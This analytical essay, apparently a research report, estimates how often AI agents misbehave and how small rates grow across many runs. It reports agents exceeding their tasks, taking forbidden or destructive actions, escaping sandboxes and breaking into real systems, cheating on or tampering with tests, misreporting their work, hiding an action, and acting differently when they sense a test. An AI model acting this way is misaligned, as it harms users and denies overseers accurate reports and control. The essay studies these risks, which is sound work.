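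The table compares ways of checking the same $4,000 job when each run costs $300 and succeeds half the time. It assumes that each unnoticed failure costs the buyer $10,000. The other figures are also assumptions.

| How the buyer checks | Cost per check | Failures missed | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable automatic tests | $20 | 1% | $2,350 |
| Half a day of expert review | $400 | 10% | $3,000 |
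| Expert retraces half of the work | $2,000 | 10% | $4,600 |
| No check | $0 | 100% | $5,300 |

A person doing the job alone costs $4,000, so the same agent saves 41% in the first case and loses money in the last two. In the third case, the agent would have to succeed about 63% of the time to break even.

### Will checking become the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly with cheaper computing and more accumulated knowledge, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes for mistakes to become visible. As agents take on longer tasks, the work they can do grows faster than the work people can afford to check. The theory divides work into four zones:

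| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

In the Runaway Risk Zone, a company gains by using agents without checking their work, especially if other people bear part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards using agents this way. Output would then look impressive by every available measure while more and more of it was wrong in ways nobody had measured.

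Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and companies are giving those simpler jobs to agents. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That supports the claim that there are fewer junior jobs, but it will take years to find out whether this leads to a shortage of experts, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that people could gain experience faster by practising on AI simulations.

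In GDPval, almost all of the cost of trying GPT-5 was the reviewer's time, which fits the basic claim. But a review bottleneck of that size would still leave room for large gains. A professional who needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one could get through 3.7 times as many tasks by only reviewing, if the agent's work were always good enough. Better or cheaper agents could not raise that further unless reviewing also became faster.

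The main disagreement is over whether AI can take over the reviewing. Catalini and colleagues think it creates false confidence, because the agent and the AI reviewer tend to miss the same errors. Toloka's finding that models from different developers often make identical errors supports this view. But a model that OpenAI trained to compare GDPval results agreed with human experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another. These findings are compatible, because an AI reviewer can be nearly as good as a person on average and still miss the errors that agents make most often, which are the ones a buyer most needs it to find.

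The theory does not estimate how fast checking costs will fall. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools for summarising an agent's actions could make experts faster, and firms have a strong incentive to build them. A firm can also turn an expert's repeated judgments into tests, as it would for any software it expected to keep changing. Checking is therefore most likely to hold back the use of agents in work where each job is different and mistakes take months to appear, such as research planning.

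Firms may also be tempted to check more reliable agents less. At a 50% success rate, checking in the example is worth the money once an unnoticed failure costs more than about $4,900. At 99%, the threshold rises to about $48,000, because the buyer would spend $400 each time to look for a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs. Even if checking for failures is no longer worth the money, a firm that stops may miss misbehaviour in runs that succeed.

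## How often agents do things nobody asked for

Much of the misbehaviour in successful runs is minor. In one training episode, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had built a command-line feature, and the user asked only how it worked. While preparing the explanation, the agent noticed a bug in its own code. It considered asking whether to fix it, but then fixed it without asking, added six tests and told the user what it had done.

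Published rates of misbehaviour range from nearly half of all test runs to less than one model response in 10,000. They differ so much because researchers count different things, and because in some tests, by design, the agent can succeed only by breaking a rule.

### Five kinds of misbehaviour

The bug-fixing episode comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training and to read about 400 transcripts in full. A person then checked the notable claims. The *System Card* lists the behaviours found, mostly using words such as "frequently" instead of giving rates.

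Opus 5 often exceeded its task by adding fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested, especially when coding. In every episode that the reviewers read in full, it disclosed what it had added, though sometimes only partly.

Destroying data does more damage, because the user may not be able to recover it. Anthropic saw some cases where agents took forbidden or possibly irreversible steps without asking, and others where they used access they were not meant to have. During one evaluation, an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by illegitimate means.

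An agent can also game the measure of success, for example by editing or deleting a test that its code fails. And it can misreport what it did. Opus 5 guessed "B" on a cube-folding puzzle in its private reasoning, then told the user it had compared the lines on the faces. In another episode, it settled on a score of 0.85 several times in its reasoning but answered 0.82 without explanation.

One event can fall into several categories. For example, the agent in Wang and colleagues' study that renamed itself "Alex Turner" both misused its access and misreported its progress. Misreporting matters most for the statistics because it can hide the other four categories from anyone who relies on the agent's account of its work.

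### Tests that tempt the agent

Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one of Anthropic's tests, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic designed the test so that the agent had to either break the rules by escaping or fail the task.

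Agents face that choice much less often in ordinary use, because most tasks can be done within the rules. If it came up in one ordinary run in 1,000, and the agent behaved as it did in the test, it would try to escape in about one run in 67,000. Nobody has published how often the choice comes up in practice. It probably becomes more common as people give agents harder jobs, some of which are impossible.

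The overall rate of misbehaviour could also be higher than 1.5%, because the test measures only how an agent responds to one kind of temptation. An agent that never tries to leave its sandbox can still delete the wrong folder inside it. The test is useful for comparing models and finding faults before release.

The table gives rates from several tests of this kind. The figures for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior* and *Reward Hacking*, two summaries of Anthropic's April system card. The sandbox figures for the Mythos 5 and Claude 5.5 models come from Siren, a test with more than 1,700 scenarios, as reported in Chinese in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

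| What the agent did | Share of test cases, oldest model first |
|---|---|
| Failed a test of destructive actions | Opus 4.5: 25.0%; Opus 4.6: 8.2%; Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Cheated on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0%; Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Cheated on impossible tasks in graphical programs | Opus 4.6: 24.0%; Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| Used something outside the sandbox without reasonable authorisation | Mythos 5: 25.8%; Mythos 5.1: 12.7%; Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2: 0.6% to 1.6% |

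The measured rate of misbehaviour can depend as much on what researchers count as on the model. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. This is more than ten times the rate in the last row, which counts only cases where the agent went on to use what it found without reasonable authorisation. Anthropic warns that none of these rates are probabilities for real use.

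The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity tests this summer, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Red Sky Alliance reports that the actions occurred in ten of the institute's 122 runs. At least one agent tried to cover up what it had done. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

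Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but the institute warns against reading its count as a rate. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and given them open internet access to measure their full abilities. The actions were also concentrated in a few runs. If 19 actions had been scattered at random over 122 runs, they would have affected about 18. Counting actions rather than runs can therefore make misbehaviour look more widespread than it is.

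### What developers find in real use

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. It caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. Misleading answers above a certain severity also occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and attempts to enter a service illegitimately were rarer still. Anthropic concluded that the model tried to get around restrictions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a separate goal of its own.

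This is closer to a rate for ordinary use than any test result is, but it is a rate per completion, which is a single response from the model. An agent usually produces one at every step. If exactly 0.01% of completions were bad and they were spread evenly, about 10% of 1,000-step runs would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and bad actions tend to cluster in the same runs.

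The figure could also be too low because it leaves out unrequested additions, perhaps the most common kind of misbehaviour, and counts only what an automated monitor noticed. A Claude model that reviewed a draft of the card objected that Anthropic had understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and Anthropic revised the text. The figure could be too high because the monitored traffic includes some evaluations, which may contain more temptations than office work does.

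OpenAI has a similar system. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, it reviews tens of millions of interactions by the company's internal coding agents and flags actions that depart from what the user wanted. Monitoring on that scale can detect behaviour too rare to show up in a few thousand test runs.

### The September reviews

In late September, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Mills' unnamed sources described agents bypassing restrictions, leaving sandboxes, taking over websites and trying to avoid monitoring. The episodes came from internal testing and real use, and included failed and successful attempts. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, but they include the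 July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The article doesn't give enough information to turn tens of thousands of episodes into a rate, partly because some of them happened outside testing. The companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and in some of them the testers are trying to provoke misbehaviour. The rate would be 4% if 20,000 episodes came from 500,000 runs, but about one in 24,000 if they came from 481 million.

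The larger number is the size of a search Anthropic made that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

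Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts from evaluations where it thought Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incidents as serious as these four.

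Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because most of the added transcripts come from runs where a break-in was never likely. Even the higher rate may be too low for someone running cybersecurity tests, since many of the 141,000 runs may have had no working internet connection. The scan looked only for internet access, so it would not have found an agent that deleted local files or lied about its results.

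Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, because nobody there tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and Anthropic's products have safeguards that the evaluations lacked. Those are good reasons to expect few break-ins, but they give little reason to expect few deleted files or false reports. The incidents still led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

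### 3,607 complaints and no denominator

Reports from users cover ordinary work that the developers' tests may miss. The largest public collection is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, with 3,607 reports. It draws on posts from GitHub, where programmers report software faults, and from the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorted the reports into fourteen categories, and the compilers published those with a confidence of at least 0.9. They also collected posts from X and records from the AI Incident Database, but left these out for licensing reasons.

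A report can be in several categories, so the counts below overlap.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Matching categories and number of reports |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the task | Overeagerness 1,566; excessive exploration 84 |
| Destroying data | Destructive actions 622 |
| Using access without permission | Unauthorised access 237; credential misuse 49 |
| Gaming the measure of success | Reward hacking 217; metric spoofing 87; test tampering 45 |
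| Misreporting results | No listed category |

Another 1,555 reports are labelled "other misalignment", a label that probably covers many of the false claims of success. The compilers have not verified the reports, and they rate most events as causing little or no lasting harm.

Nobody can calculate a rate from the collection, because the total number of runs is unknown. If users had made 10 million runs, 3,607 events would be about one in 2,800 runs. If they had made 10 billion, it would be about one in 2.8 million. The number of events is uncertain too. Most people who lose an hour to an overeager agent don't post about it publicly, and some who do may be blaming the agent for their own unclear instructions.

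Even the shares of each category are unreliable, because users are likely to notice and publicise a deleted database but may never discover a faked test result. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how much selection can skew these shares. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. In Anthropic's review of ordinary training episodes, by contrast, the agent usually announced its unrequested changes.

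A rise in reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many times agents were run. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes another collection, of 698 incidents from public transcripts, in which the number of incidents rose fivefold in six months. If the use of agents also grew fivefold, the rate per run did not change. Spending on coding agents inside OpenAI has recently been doubling about every month, which would be a 64-fold increase in six months. Few other organisations can have grown their use that fast.

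### Whether newer models misbehave less

On Anthropic's tests, newer models clearly do things nobody asked for less often. The failure rate on the test of destructive actions fell about thirtyfold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, in less than half a year. Unauthorised use of things outside the sandbox fell at least sixteenfold from Mythos 5 to the newest models. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did better than other recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits.

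These models have not behaved worse overall as they have become more capable. Anthropic rated Opus 4.8 better than Opus 4.7 on most of its alignment measures. Sonnet 5 was less prone than Sonnet 4.6 to risky behaviour on its own initiative, but Anthropic still found it less well aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

The improvement is uneven, however. Mythos Preview did very well on the test of destructive actions, but its successor Mythos 5 misused outside resources in a quarter of the Siren cases and took 17 of the 19 actions that the UK institute recorded. Opus 5 was less reckless than earlier models, yet it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than the others tested. This makes it more vulnerable to misuse, but it does not count as misbehaviour,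 because the user wants the harm.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than its predecessors did, but Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found cases where it was aware of a grader without mentioning it. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment tests do not reuse prompts or detailed scenarios from training. This makes it less likely that the models have learned the tests.

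The published figures do not yet show a falling rate in real use, which would be the best evidence. Opus 5 had better audit scores than Mythos 5, but Anthropic's monitoring found that the two models got around restrictions about equally often. Both rates were below 0.01%, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one developer, and there is no comparable series for OpenAI or Google.

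### Training that rewards measured success

Reinforcement learning may push in the opposite direction. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay by the compilers of the user reports, argues that agents do too little and too much for the same reason. Developers score coding agents largely on whether tests pass and whether a model trained on human preferences rates the output highly. An agent that only appears to finish can score as well as one that does the work, so training encourages sham results.

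Developers respond to sham work by training agents more to complete tasks. But if this training rewards agents more for overriding a restriction and finishing than for stopping and admitting failure, it makes overreach more likely and could produce agents that ignore permissions.

The user reports do not test this argument because they contain nothing about how the models were trained. The essay treats both problems as reward hacking, but the classifier gave only 6% of the reports that label. Many of the overeagerness cases could have a simpler cause, such as an agent misjudging what its user would welcome. Training also does not always reward overreach. Opus 5 earned no reward in the episode where it fixed a bug instead of just explaining its code.

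Other evidence supports the essay better. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that studies and warns about risks from advanced AI, concludes that modern agents often cheat, sometimes while citing the instruction that forbids it. It quotes Kunvar Thaman's finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, the agent's written reasoning included an explicit rationale. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies partly blamed their incidents on very hard or even impossible tasks that drove agents to cheat.

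Opus 5 also showed signs of the habit outside training. During internal use, it broke an explicit rule about how to retrieve web pages and did not tell the user. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and the output suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see its action, although there was no training grader. This is what one would expect if training had taught the model to please graders, but it is only one transcript, and the translation may be imperfect.

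The test results in the table fit this too. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, failures on the test of destructive actions fell by 90%, but cheating on impossible coding problems fell by only a sixth. Developers can train against deleting data without working against the reward for success, because deleting data seldom helps an agent pass a test, whereas cheating often does. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap between the two declines is large.

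Explicit instructions not to cheat reduced cheating more in the newer model, Mythos Preview. With the instruction, it cheated on 20.0% of the impossible coding problems, compared with 37.5% without it, and on 3.8% of the impossible tasks in graphical programs, compared with 13.3%. The same kind of instruction reduced Opus 4.6's cheating on the coding problems from 45.0% to 37.5%, but on the graphical tasks its rate was higher with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). Developers therefore seem to be reducing misbehaviour faster than reward for measured success increases it, but making the least progress where breaking the rules improves the score.

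### Comparison with people

Employees also make unrequested changes, delete the wrong files and exaggerate how carefully they checked something. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks, permissions and temptations and watch both equally closely. None of the rates above has a human equivalent measured that way. Companies can record every step an agent takes, but they usually learn of an employee's misconduct only when somebody notices it, so comparing the recorded rates would understate how often people misbehave.

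The comparison should also be per unit of work, because one run can replace anything from minutes to months of human labour. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one run in 1,000. If each run is a job like gotree, which would take an engineer 80 to 680 hours, that is one incident per 40 to 340 years of full-time human work, and few employers could be sure that their staff do better. If each run is a half-hour errand, the rate is one incident every three months, and an employee would probably be dismissed for that.

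## What small rates become across many users and long runs

If agents ran a hypothetical 10 million half-hour errands a day, one serious incident per 1,000 errands would mean 10,000 serious incidents a day.

### The expected number of events and the chance of any

Let *q* be the chance that a run contains misbehaviour and *N* the number of runs. The expected number of bad runs is *Nq*, whether or not the runs are independent. The chance of at least one bad run is a different quantity, and the usual formula for it does require independence:

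$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-q)^N$$

When *q* is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−*Nq*), so the expected number determines the chance.

| Expected number of bad runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of events and the chance of at least one are nearly equal when both are small, so they are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) treats them as equal in a footnote about a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected number is one harmful answer a day, but more than a third of days would have none. The chance of at least one matters most when a single event would be intolerable. Once that chance is close to 100%, it no longer distinguishes ten events from ten thousand,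 and the expected number is more useful.

For a run of length *T* with a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of misbehaviour is:

$$q = 1 - e^{-hT}$$

Suppose a five-minute errand has a one-in-100,000 chance of misbehaviour, which is a hazard of 0.00012 per hour. At the same hazard, the chance is about one in 600 for a 14-hour run and 5.3% for a 19-day run. Doubling the length of a run nearly doubles the risk as long as the risk is small. If the hazard is constant, the expected number of events depends only on total running time, so it is the same for a hundred one-hour runs as for one hundred-hour run.

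If the hazard changes during a run, *hT* becomes the sum of the hazard over the run. The evidence on whether the hazard rises or falls is about failure, and the hazard of misbehaviour may change differently. For example, an agent may become likely to break a rule only late in a run, after it has tried everything else.

### Why a clean test leaves so much open

Suppose a developer watches *n* independent test runs and sees no misbehaviour. The 95% upper limit on the misbehaviour rate *q* is the rate at which all *n* runs would be clean only 5% of the time. It solves (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean runs the limit is about 3 in 10,000, or up to about 3,000 bad runs a day at 10 million runs a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that.

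Lowering the limit to one bad run a day would take 30 million clean runs. These would cost $30 million at $1 each, or $7.5 billion at $251 each, which is what gotree cost. Someone or something would also have to check them all for misbehaviour.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published rate of 0%, without a number of trials or a rounding rule, does not establish that there were no events. If the rate was rounded to the nearest whole per cent, it could be almost 0.5%, which at 10 million runs a day is almost 50,000 bad runs.

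*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any feasible number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a test that finds no harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. Counting borderline cases as well can raise the rate enough to measure it, but the test then measures a different event.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested new models on real conversations, partly to make the models less likely to recognise a test. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and prohibited content. A model asked to detect tests classified at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests,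 but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. At 10 million responses a day, that would mean 170 predicted cases and 3,520 actual ones. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they think they can reduce those differences.

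Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures if it is too small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The main results also concern single chat replies. For agents, the simulation has to imitate files, networks and other tools, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a trial with OpenAI's internal coding agents, a second model simulated the tools. When it had access to the original run, the code and past tool results, a detector model could not reliably tell the simulated runs from real ones.

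Tests can also miss whole kinds of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will contain a type of failure that no earlier session did. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. A classic estimate is the share of observations that belong to species seen exactly once. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on this chance that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough.

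The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which a language model had found failures that they grouped into 538 types. The chance that a session would reveal a new type was about 15% at the start, when every failure was new, and was still just under 10% after 3,000 sessions, so more than half of the failures at that point would have been of a new type. The result depends on how finely the researchers divide failures, and many of these types were ordinary mistakes. But a developer who fixes every problem found in a few thousand sessions should still expect users to find others.

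How high the risk could still be after a clean test record also depends on whether an agent can build on its earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones, such as the steps an agent would need to set up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent just before each milestone ten times, and it fails all 40 times. They want 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

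The record supports up to 169 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. When the chance *p* of passing each milestone is small, the risk over *B* attempts is about *Bp*⁴ in the first case and (*Bp*)⁴/24 in the second, so it grows much faster with the number of attempts when the agent keeps its progress. A long run that saves its files and notes is closer to the second case.

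### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong, by estimating the probability that each prompt produces a bad answer instead of recording only whether it did. If a model refuses one prompt 999 times in 1,000 and another 999,999 times in a million, both will probably look safe in a single try, but the first is 1,000 times as likely to fail.

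The largest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The points tend to fall near a straight line, which the researchers extend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

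Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce a bad answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest of the original 1,000.

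The method can also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts produces a bad answer. Because each prompt has its own probability *pᵢ* of producing one, the formula becomes 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*), where ∏ means the product over all prompts. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is especially dangerous.

In the main tests, models received up to 100,000 generated requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Some were much further off, which raised the average error to about fiftyfold, but the probabilities were often so small that even a large ratio was a small absolute difference. The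 forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

These requests test misuse, where the user wants the harm. Jones and colleagues also gave a model up to 100,000 different system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but choosing an answer is very different from taking an action in the middle of a 14-hour run.

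The researchers extrapolated at most about a thousandfold and assumed that people would use the model as they had in the test. Extrapolating a thousandfold from 10,000 test runs covers 10 million runs, which is only the first day of use at 10 million runs a day.

Later work has shown how the second assumption can fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and tried to forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models tested.

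A rare type of prompt is one possible cause. In another of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted only to ordinary prompts can't predict the risk from a type that is missing from the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the models to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the error by a factor of 3.2. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. The training also helps only with types of input that the developer can include in it.

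Angell and colleagues estimated each prompt's probability of getting a harmful answer, matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They sampled from a version of the model that they had altered to be less safe, then weighted each answer to correct for the alteration. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the probability. One question about spreading xenophobia had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while a paraphrase had a 19% chance. A developer who tests only one wording of a request may therefore learn little about how the model responds to other wordings.

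Other methods search directly for the inputs that fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on these inputs, then corrects for the skewed sample. It found that even among models with more than 99.9% accuracy, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which matters when the models handle millions of requests.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often rare events happen by working in stages. If one response in ten passes a mild threshold, and one in ten of those passes a stricter one, four such stages reach events that happen once in 10,000 responses. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations in tests for extremely long or repetitive answers. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

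### Hours, steps or consequential actions

All of these calculations require a unit of exposure, and the choice of unit makes a large difference. The run in which an agent renamed itself "Alex Turner" lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, but Wang and colleagues count only two changes to anything outside the agent. Those changes, the renamed account and the message to the wrong colleague, caused the damage.

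*From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses the term "consequential actions" for tool calls that change an application's state or have external effects, such as refunding a customer. The table shows how the choice of unit changes a forecast, assuming that testers saw one harmful event per 10,000 runs like the Alex Turner run and that the risk grows in proportion to the chosen unit. The figures for the other two jobs are made up.

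| | Tested run | Overnight coding job | Handling refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 22 minutes | 14 hours | 11 minutes |
| Steps | 98 | 840 | 49 |
| Consequential actions | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Events per 10,000 runs, by running time | 1 | 38 | 0.5 |
| Events per 10,000 runs, by steps | 1 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Events per 10,000 runs, by consequential actions | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The coding job is 76 times as risky as the refund job if we measure risk by running time, but only a fifth as risky if we measure it by the number of consequential actions.

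Running time is the easiest unit to record but probably the worst for forecasting. An agent can add hours without doing anything by sleeping until its time is up, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko observed. Steps are a better unit, but mistakes increase the count. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

Rates of deleted files, unwanted purchases and leaked data are best measured per consequential action, because each of these harms requires one. False reports are better measured per report that people rely on, because an agent can make a false report in its final message without changing anything. Consequential actions also vary in risk. A refund based on a record that the agent has just checked is safer than one based on a guess, and editing a scratch file is safer than editing a live database.

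A rate also depends on the mix of work. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) borrows a term from software engineering, the "operational profile", for the tasks and conditions that a user will give a system. Two firms can use the same agent and count the same actions, but have very different rates because their operational profiles differ.

### The race between rates and exposure

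The expected number of events is the number of runs × consequential actions per run × the rate of events per consequential action. If consequential actions per run grow tenfold in a year, the rate has to fall tenfold to keep the risk per run constant. If the number of runs also triples, the rate has to fall thirtyfold to keep the expected total constant.

The rate for Anthropic's models has fallen that much on the test of destructive actions, but their rate of cheating on impossible coding problems fell by only a sixth. If the rate of misbehaviour in real use fell by a sixth while exposure grew thirtyfold, there would be 25 times as many incidents.

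Rates in real use seem to fall more slowly than the best test results. Rates that fell tenfold a year would have dropped by a factor of about 1.8 in the roughly three months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But Williams and colleagues found that the rates for nine of their 20 categories changed by less than a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Many of these categories concern what a chat model writes rather than what an agent does, so they are only indirect evidence about consequential actions.

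Tenfold growth in exposure per run is also an assumption. It is based on METR's time horizon, which grows about tenfold a year at the November rate. But the horizon measures the hardest work an agent can complete in half its attempts, and most people give agents much shorter jobs. A difficult piece of software may also need thousands of edits in an isolated folder but only one consequential action, the release.

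Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show that use can lag far behind ability. In interactive sessions, only one turn in 1,000 (the period the agent works before returning to the user) lasted longer than about 42 minutes, according to an Anthropic passage that Ftrain quotes. At the time, METR put the time horizon at nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, partly because in practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

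However, the longest turns were quickly getting longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the same 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. At that rate it doubles about every four months, which is close to the growth rate of METR's horizon. The median turn was much shorter, so this growth may not reflect ordinary use.

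Exposure can also grow without longer runs. Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without approving each step, which removes a chance to stop a bad action. More people are also using agents. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it.

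If the number of consequential actions grows faster than the rate of misbehaviour per action falls, total harm rises, but harm per hour of human work replaced may not. A run that takes ten times as many consequential actions may also replace ten times as much work. Harm per hour would then stay the same, provided the misbehaviour rate per action and the average harm per incident did not change. It would rise if agents took more consequential actions for each hour of work they replaced, for example because firms gave them access to more live systems.

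### When many runs go wrong together

Millions of runs may share a model, a tool or an instruction, so they are not fully independent. This correlation changes how events are spread over time but not the expected number of events, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are related. All three cases in the table have 10 million runs a day and an average of one event a day.

| How runs go wrong | Days with any events | Average number of events on such a day |
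|---|---|---|
| Each run independently has a one-in-10-million chance | 63% | 1.6 |
| On one day in 1,000, a shared fault affects one run in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
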